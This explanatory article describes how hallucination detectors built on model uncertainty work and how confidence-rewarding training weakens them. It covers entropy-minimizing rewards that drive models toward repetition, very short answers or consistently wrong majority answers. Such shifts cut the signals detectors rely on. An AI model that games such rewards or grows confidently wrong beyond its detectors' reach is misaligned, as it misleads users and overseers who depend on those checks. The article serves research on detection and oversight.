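# How entropy-minimizing training weakens the uncertainty signals used to detect hallucinations

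## Uncertainty signals and how they are used to catch hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent answer from a language model that is false or unsupported. A model may invent a court case or give the wrong dose of a drug, and readers usually cannot spot the error from the writing because the model's correct answers read the same way. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which score how likely each answer is to be wrong. Some detectors check the claim on the internet or with another model. Many others need only the model that wrote the answer, and measure how uncertain that model was.

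Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort more than thirty methods of measuring uncertainty by the information they use: token probabilities, agreement among several answers, the model's internal activations, or the model's own assessment when prompted. In practice, an operator picks a threshold and flags every answer whose uncertainty is above it. This works only if there is uncertainty to measure, and some training methods reward a model for being confident.

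Most experiments in this area compare an answer with a reference answer and record whether it is wrong. They measure errors in general rather than hallucinations, so an invented court case counts the same as an arithmetic mistake.

### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

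$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. At $T=1$ the distribution stays as the model produced it. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more likely, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The program draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

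Because tokens are drawn at random, one question can yield different answers on different runs. Near temperature zero, sampling almost always picks the most probable token, so the runs look alike. Detectors often use both low and higher temperatures. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) took one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and judged whether it was right, then drew ten more at temperature 1 to see how much they varied.

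### The uncertainty signals

**Sequence log-probability.** The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$, the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. A higher value (closer to zero) means more confidence. The trouble is length. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a fifty-token answer about 0.005, although the model was equally sure at each step. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by $N$. (Perplexity, a common figure in this literature, is the exponential of minus that average.) Farquhar's group used length normalization while conceding that it has little theoretical justification. Its effect also varies with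 the material: Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that it mattered a good deal on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage with answers of mixed length, and not at all on TriviaQA, a trivia set whose answers run to a word or a short phrase.

**Token entropy.** Log-probability looks at the tokens that the program happened to draw. Entropy looks at everything else it could have drawn. It measures the spread of the next-token distribution, and for a complete response one usually averages it over positions:

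$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

Pesaranghader and Li (2026) give a one-token example in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. A sentence about the Bank of Canada and interest rates could continue with "raise" at probability 0.6, "cut" at 0.3 or "hold" at 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one of the three words had probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy would fall to about 0.39 nats.

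Both measures need the model's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Both also react to wording. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" looks uncertain, even though the two sentences mean the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token likelihood and entropy cannot on their own distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from a question that has several valid answers.

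**Sampling disagreement.** One can also ignore the probabilities, put the same question to the model $M$ times, and see how much the answers differ. With a similarity score $s(y_j, y_k)$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers, a simple version is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<k} s(y_j, y_k)$$

that is, one minus the average similarity over all pairs. The similarity score can be as crude as the overlap in words. This needs only the text, so it works on any model that an outsider can query, at the price of generating several answers for each question.

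**Semantic entropy.** Word overlap still confuses phrasing with content. Semantic entropy deals with this by sorting the sampled answers into groups that share a meaning and computing the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls into meaning group $c$.

Suppose ten sampled answers to a question about when a bridge opened come out in various wordings, but five of them amount to 1932, three to 1930 and two to 1923. The groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

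$$SE = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats.}$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, whether or not they are true. For the ten answers in the example, sampling disagreement is 0.69 when similarity is 1 within a group and 0 across groups, since 31 of the 45 pairs disagree.

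The calculation above counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, and in their tests it did about as well as the full version without needing probabilities. The full version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Kuhn's group had used a slightly different estimate that averages the logarithms of the group probabilities with equal weight.

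Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. If the question is what the capital of France is, for example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. A separate language model makes these judgments. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model that specializes in entailment, checked it by hand on 300 generations, and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The grouping can still go wrong when it depends on context. In one case from the 2024 study, some answers put the launch of a television service in 1998 and others on 1 October 1998. The entailment model counted these as different meanings, so the detector flagged a correct answer.

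**Verbalized confidence.** Finally, a prompt can ask the model how sure it is that its answer is right, as a number from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. The detector reads this number from the generated text. The number is not calculated from the probabilities that produced the answer, so it may not match them. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and then measures the probability of the token "True".

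### How to tell whether a signal is any good

A confidence signal can be useful in two quite different ways, and a model can lose one while it keeps the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into $K$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

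$$ECE = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_k) - conf(B_k)\,\bigr|$$

where $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Take a hundred answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 45 of these (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.6, and 22 of them (55%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

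Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

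Ties affect the AUROC because each tied pair of right and wrong answers counts as half a point. For example, two right answers might have semantic entropies of 0 and 0.50, and two wrong answers 0 and 1.03. Comparing each wrong answer with each right answer gives four pairs. The wrong answer at 1.03 has higher entropy than both right answers, so it scores two points. The wrong answer at 0 scores half a point for its tie with the right answer at 0, and nothing against the right answer at 0.50, which has higher entropy. The AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625.

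A model can be well calibrated even when its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so ECE applies to it only after someone fits a conversion from entropy to the chance of being right, but AUROC applies directly.

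Selective prediction uses an uncertainty signal to decide whether to answer a question. The system answers when its risk score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model would get 70 of 100 questions right, and a detector lets through 60 questions of which 54 are right, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 10%, compared with a 30% error rate without abstention. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator chooses a tolerable error rate, then sets the highest threshold that keeps errors within that limit on a held-out set of questions with known answers. Users can rely on that limit only if the signal behaves in use as it did on the held-out set.

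### Where semantic entropy came from, and what it claimed

Much later work uses semantic entropy as the baseline for detecting hallucinations. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it at Oxford in 2023 and tested it on OPT, a family of openly available models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. With ten samples per question, the largest model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, where it was right far more often, the figures were 1.77 and 1.27. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Lower temperatures gave more accurate answers and higher ones gave more varied answers. Detection worked best in between, at 0.5, so the signal already depended on how varied the model's output was.

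The method became widely known through a study that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2024. They aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, though nothing in the prompt explains the difference.

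The test covered six models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct) and five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. Some of these sets provide supporting passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. Averaged over the thirty combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the sampled strings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 minor public figures and broke these into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. The discrete version of semantic entropy detected the false claims better than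 the two detectors it was compared with.

These scores are for models from 2023. Later groups have tested semantic entropy on newer models, often as a baseline for their own methods, as in *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Published scores on TriviaQA vary widely.

| Test | Model | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT 30B | 0.83 |
| Kang and colleagues | LLaMA-3 8B | 0.799 |
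| Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.813 |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.579 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 0.844 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Ministral 8B | 0.823 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 |

The groups used different procedures, so the table cannot show whether scores declined or improved over time. It shows that a score from one model and set-up poorly predicts the score from another. Showing that some kind of training damaged the detector requires testing the same model before and after that training, on the same questions.

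Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. If a model has absorbed a common misconception from its training data, it will repeat the misconception every time, the samples will agree, and semantic entropy will be low. The same goes for systematic failures of reasoning, and for models that are confidently wrong because their training objective pushed them there. The paper treats these as different mechanisms that need different remedies. Because its scoring counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, it reasonably describes its results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. But a wrong answer harms the user whichever mechanism produced it, and further training can turn an error that used to vary into one that repeats.

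### Three kinds of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems with known answers, and a program checks each attempt, typically giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. RLVR therefore uses correct answers in training, unlike label-free methods, which base the reward on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers.

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). Training makes responses that score above the group's average more probable. GRPO works with any reward, so it can be used for both RLVR and label-free training.

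Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A response can be preferred for its tone, so the preferred response is not necessarily correct.

### The assumption that the detectors share

All of these signals depend on a model being less certain when it is wrong. The first semantic-entropy experiment supported this assumption by counting distinct meanings, but for a long time most papers on sampling took it for granted. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) stated and tested the version behind sampling-based detectors: a correct answer resembles the other sampled answers more than an incorrect one does. The study drew thirty answers per question over a range of temperatures, on eight datasets covering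 question answering, summarization and the translation of plain-language questions into database queries. The hypothesis held on average on every dataset, but more weakly for individual questions, which are what a detector has to judge.

On two sets of database questions, the pattern was also weaker in a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on such queries with supervised learning than in a Code Llama model given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence at best, because the comparison is between two different models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, and the training was ordinary supervised learning with no reward for confidence. The suggestion is still consistent with how the signals are defined. Log-probability, disagreement and semantic entropy are calculated without checking whether an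 answer is true, so they can be used to detect errors only as long as the model's wrong answers remain more uncertain than its right ones.

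## How rewarding confidence concentrates a model's answers

RLVR needs problems with known answers, which somebody has to write or check. Label-free training avoids that work by rewarding a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question. The idea is older than language models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) traces it to classifiers, which researchers were already training on unlabelled examples in 2004 by pushing each prediction towards certainty.

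Rewarding confidence is meant to raise accuracy, on the assumption that a reasonably good model is right more often when it is confident. But the reward does not depend on whether an answer is true. If the model initially favours a wrong answer, training makes it favour that answer more, which leaves less uncertainty for a detector to measure.

### Rewards computed from the model's own output

Write $H_i$ for the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $i$ of a response $s$ with $N$ tokens. The most direct reward is the negative of the total:

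$$r_{\text{token}}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls reinforcement learning with this reward EM-RL-token. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by $N$ and calls its method RENT. RENT's reward is token entropy with the sign reversed, so it trains a model to lower the same number that a token-entropy detector uses.

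A close relative is the log-probability of the whole response, which Agarwal and colleagues use in EM-RL-sequence:

$$r_{\text{sequence}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x) = \log P(s \mid x)$$

This reward depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled, while entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens it could have sampled instead. Other groups have used the probability as the reward, rather than its logarithm.

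Self-certainty, the reward in a method called Intuitor, measures how far each next-token distribution lies from a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary $V$ would be equally likely:

$$r_{\text{certainty}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v \in V}\frac{1}{|V|}\log\frac{1/|V|}{p_i(v)}$$

If "raise", "cut" and "hold" were the only words in the vocabulary for the earlier sentence about the Bank of Canada, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give a self-certainty of 0.24. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 0.93.

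Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) ignores the token probabilities and holds a vote. The model answers a question several times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer $a(s)$ is the most common one, $a_{\text{maj}}$, and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(s) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(s) = a_{\text{maj}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Recall the ten answers about the opening of a bridge, of which five gave 1932, three 1930 and two 1923. The five responses with 1932 earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so GRPO gives the responses with 1932 a score of +1 and the others −1, and training makes 1932 more likely. It does so even if the bridge opened in 1930. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which suits mathematics better than prose. (EMPO, a variant for free text, rewards each response by the share of samples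 with the same meaning and so lowers semantic entropy.)

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a method without any reinforcement learning, which they call EM-FT. They sample a response from the model and treat its total token entropy as a loss, which gradient descent then reduces directly. The effect on a single next-token distribution follows from the softmax formula. If the logits could move freely, a small step of gradient descent would change the logit $z_v$ in proportion to

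$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\,\bigl(\log p(v) + H\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is positive when $p(v)$ is larger than $e^{-H}$. In the Bank of Canada sentence, $H$ is 0.90 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.41, so the logit of "raise" goes up and the logits of "cut" and "hold" go down. The calculation doesn't depend on what the bank actually did.

EM-FT and EM-RL-token both reduce a model's expected total entropy, which depends on how peaked its distributions are at each position and on which responses it tends to write. EM-FT sharpens the distributions along text the model has already sampled, while EM-RL-token makes whole responses more likely if their entropy was low.

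### The case for entropy minimization

The early results were good. Agarwal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on mathematics and the other on programming, using 60,000 prompts in total. They compared label-free training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which scores each response against the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. They also tried a softer form of voting, which rewards each response according to the share of samples with the same answer.

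| Training | Correct answers used | Mathematics, average % | Programming, average % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| EM-FT | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Share of agreeing samples | no | 40.7 | not applicable |
| EM-RL-sequence | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token scored higher than GRPO on both averages without using correct answers as a reward. EM-FT came close in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the compute, but it improved programming performance little.

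The choice of model contributed to these results. When the same group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, RLOO raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 40.6% to 52.0%. The three entropy methods reached between 41.0% and 42.2%, and all three lowered the model's score on Minerva, another mathematics test. On a task about predicting what a particular person would value, the best of them raised a Qwen model's score from 65.9% to 66.3%. The group concludes that entropy minimization works best when a model's confidence already correlates with correctness. It also used a validation set to stop its reinforcement-learning runs early, which probably avoided the decline seen in longer runs.

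Some of the gain may come from concentrating the output rather than from learning. In a further experiment, the group left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted the logits at each generation step to reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution. The average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 44.2% to 46.4%. The adjustment never changes which token is most probable, but it makes sampling a different token less likely.

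Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved most on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems, where its score rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. On MATH-500, its score rose from 76.2% to 82.3%.

A model can lose marks just for putting its answer in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained with a reward for correct formatting only. Averaged over five benchmarks, this Qwen model scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the formatting reward and 57.7% with RENT. Formatting alone could therefore account for about a third of RENT's improvement. Random rewards did about as well as the formatting reward.

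RENT trained and tested models on the same questions for four of its five benchmarks. Training used no correct answers, but the scores still measure how well a model adapts to those questions rather than how it performs on new ones. The exception is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with separate training and test questions. Mistral improved by 11 points on GSM8K, and the other five models improved by about one point or less, although most of them had little room to improve.

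The RENT study also has a finding directly relevant to detectors. Before training, confidence near the end of a response tracked accuracy much better than confidence near the beginning. But the final-answer tokens on their own correlated poorly with accuracy in the detailed comparison, even though the paper's introduction singles them out as informative. A plausible reason is that once the working is written, the model is almost certain to produce the number that follows from it, whether or not the working is sound.

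Average confidence and average accuracy rose together during training, and Prabhudesai and colleagues take this link as a sign that the model is well calibrated overall. But it is weak evidence that a detector can use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, with confidence 0.8 on its right answers and 0.5 on its wrong ones. After training, it is right 60% of the time and has confidence 0.95 on every answer. Both averages have risen, but the AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that overconfidence could make RENT "fail catastrophically".

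### How the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues explain the gains and the dangers by the same process, sharpening. Their main derivation is for majority voting. It starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards but charges for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_{P}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[\,r(s)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

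The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained distribution $P$ has moved from the reference $P_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible distribution has a well-known form:

$$P^{*}(s \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\, e^{\,r(s)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Under voting the reward is 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the round and $p'$ is the total after it, then

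$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The derivation uses the current model as the new reference in each round, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. A majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three.

This concentration happens whether or not the favored answer is correct. Suppose the answer at 0.40 is wrong, the right one starts at 0.35, and a third has the remaining 0.25. After three rounds, the right answer has fallen to about 0.04 and the semantic entropy has dropped from 1.08 nats to 0.30. The entropy would have dropped by the same amount if the answer at 0.40 had been right.

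The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of responses that give the majority answer, even if their wording or reasoning differs. In the limit, all samples agree on the final answer, but the text leading up to it still varies. Semantic entropy over the final answers then goes to zero, while token entropy can stay above zero.

If the reference stayed fixed at the original model instead of being reset each round, and the majority answer didn't change, the optimum would be the same in every round. With $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's share would stop at 0.64. In practice, a fixed reference is far too weak a constraint, because researchers use tiny values of $\beta$ or no KL term at all. At $\beta = 0.005$, which He and colleagues tried, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. In their experiment, that penalty delayed the collapse of training by only about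 40 steps.

### Gaps in the proof

He et al. turn this into a theorem that says $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, with the shortfall $1-p$ shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that $p$ rises in every round. These assumptions don't imply the theorem when each round is a single gradient step, as in real training, because one step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. $p$ can then rise in every round and still level off below 1, as in 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.60.

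The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each round covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. If a round covers a fraction $\eta$, and $\alpha$ stands for $e^{1/\beta}$, the shortfall shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \eta\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p}$$

This factor is below 1 and gets smaller as $p$ rises, so $p$ converges to 1 geometrically. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor approaches $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals the theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta = 1$. For $\beta = 1$, the limiting factor is 0.37 with full steps and 0.94 with steps of one tenth. Ten rounds of these smaller steps raise an answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.63, slightly less than one full step does. Even with full steps, the theorem's rate holds only in the long run. In the example above, the shortfall $1-p$ shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The theorem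 is therefore right that $p$ converges to 1 if its assumptions hold, but the rate it gives is a best case.

The assumption of a stable majority is less secure. If one answer has probability 0.40 and its rival 0.35, a vote among eight samples will often go to the rival. He et al. checked stability on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority never changed, and one answer's share of the samples rose from 6.6% to 99.0% after 50 steps. However, their ordinary runs used eight samples per vote.

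For rewards other than voting, the paper sketches a proof that applies to those that increase with the probability of the response. The proof doesn't cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have peaked next-token distributions. The claim that every confidence reward sharpens the model therefore depends partly on experiments.

### What longer training does

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been tuned as an assistant, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared majority-vote rewards with RLVR on the same problems. At first, majority-vote rewards matched or beat RLVR on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on those competition problems fell. The model's token entropy also dropped faster than under RLVR.

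He and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of samples, the size of the updates and the KL penalty for five different rewards. Better settings delayed the collapse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per vote but lasted a full pass through the data with eight. The most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. They call the collapse inevitable, which slightly overstates their evidence. Self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse in their tests, though it didn't improve the model much either.

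The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly.
- The plain probability of a response drove the model towards very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product.
- Average token entropy and average log-probability drove it towards repetition, because a phrase that the model has just written is easy to predict.

Repetition undermines a detector by lowering the average entropy per token, regardless of how certain the model is about the answer. If a 200-token response averages 0.4 nats per token and the model adds 200 repeated tokens with almost zero entropy, the average falls to about 0.2.

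Collapse under majority voting is even worse for sampling-based detectors. The paper measures reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the vote gives the same reward as the correct answer would. When the majority is wrong, the two rewards match only for responses that give a different wrong answer. Reward accuracy near zero therefore means that the majority is wrong on almost every question and hardly any response gives a different wrong answer. In label-free training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of responses that agreed with the majority reached 100% by about step 180, and reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200. On almost every question, the model's sampled responses then all gave the same wrong answer. Nobody ran a detector on the model in this experiment, but samples that all agree have a semantic entropy of zero.

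The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. A Qwen model of the same size that had already been trained on worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout training, but the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

To see how training affects single questions, the researchers took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, this time with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. These changes tended to follow the sampled response with the highest reward, so the model could switch to a right answer when its most confident attempts were already right.

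### Wrong votes that help other questions

He and colleagues' results show that sharpening isn't the only effect, because training on wrong answers can also improve accuracy. They picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained with majority voting. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all 32 and agreement was still growing, yet accuracy rose on the 2024 AIME and another competition. A model's benchmark score can therefore rise while the model becomes consistently wrong on some questions. He and colleagues also report that after TTRL training on the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1% on them, while a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored only 50.8%. Pushing each question towards its initial majority answer could not have produced that improvement.

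*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A theorem about one question leaves out the effect of training on other questions, which share the same weights. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions, where a question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients account for the rest. Wrong votes matter only if their errors push the weights in a common direction, because unrelated errors largely cancel.

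Majority voting and correct answers would give updates in the same direction on all five Qwen and Llama models tested, within the margin of error. Both updates were computed on the same responses, and the comparison was corrected for sampling noise. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those, to a first approximation.

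How the errors are related matters more than how many there are. When the researchers flipped 20% of the correct-answer rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the expected update's cosine with the correct update (1 means the same direction and 0 no relation) fell to 0.29. If so, label-free training should do worst on widely shared misconceptions, where the errors on many questions resemble one another. The defence is also weaker for confidence rewards than for voting. Self-certainty, even with a correction for length, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models and between 0.76 and 0.79 on the Llama models.

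Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with votes and once with correct answers. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After training with votes, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The training set contained one of the 134 problems word for word and close matches to two more, too few to change the result. This result is good evidence that training on wrong votes can improve answers to other questions, but it comes from one model and a very short run, well inside the period in which He and colleagues also saw gains. Correct answers still did better, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on all 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for vote-based training.

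In the same runs, Wilson and colleagues tracked the gap between the share of responses that agree with the majority and the share that are right. The two shares are equal when the majority is right, so the gap comes only from questions where it is wrong. The gap stayed at 9 or 10 percentage points in the run with correct answers but grew from 9 to 15 points in the run with votes. So the model's responses came to agree more on questions it got wrong, even as its accuracy improved, which could make those errors harder to detect from disagreement. After step 15 of the run with votes, token entropy rose sharply while the votes grew more concentrated. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that rise, but it means that a detector based on token entropy and one based on sampling disagreement can give opposite readings of the same training run.

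## Overconfidence that rescaling repairs and lost ranking that it does not

Training that raises a model's confidence can hurt a hallucination detector in two ways. It can raise every confidence score while right answers still score higher than wrong ones, in which case an operator can correct the overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the scores. It can also make wrong answers score higher than right ones, and rescaling won't restore the original order. An operator often can't tell which has happened from calibration error alone.

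### Four answers before and after training

Suppose a model answers four questions, two of them correctly. The table gives its confidence in each answer before training and three ways training might change it.

| Answer | Before | Raised together | Reordered | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
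| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Before training, a threshold of 0.65 accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones. If training raises all four values but keeps their order, the AUROC stays at 1, but the same threshold now accepts all four answers and the selective risk rises from zero to 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.965 restores the original split, as does applying any increasing function that maps the new values back to the old ones. Finding either the threshold or the function normally requires some questions with known answers.

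In the reordered column, an operator can keep the right answer at 0.99 and reject the rest, but recovering the other right answer means accepting both errors too. An increasing function can stretch or squeeze the gaps between the four values, but it always leaves them in the same order. It can't separate tied values either, because equal inputs give equal outputs. (Semantic entropy produces ties when all the samples agree.)

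ECE doesn't distinguish the two middle cases. With ten bins of equal width, all four values fall in the top bin whether training raised them together or reordered them, so the ECE is 0.47 both times. AUROC measures only how the values are ranked. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because it ignores their scale, but for the same reason it can't detect that a threshold has stopped working.

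In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separate the general level of confidence, which they call *temperature*, from discrimination. The name comes from the standard repair, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number chosen after training. This is usually the number that gives the correct answers the highest probability on a set of labelled questions. The rescaling changes the confidence values that a detector uses, but the operator can still generate text at any sampling temperature.

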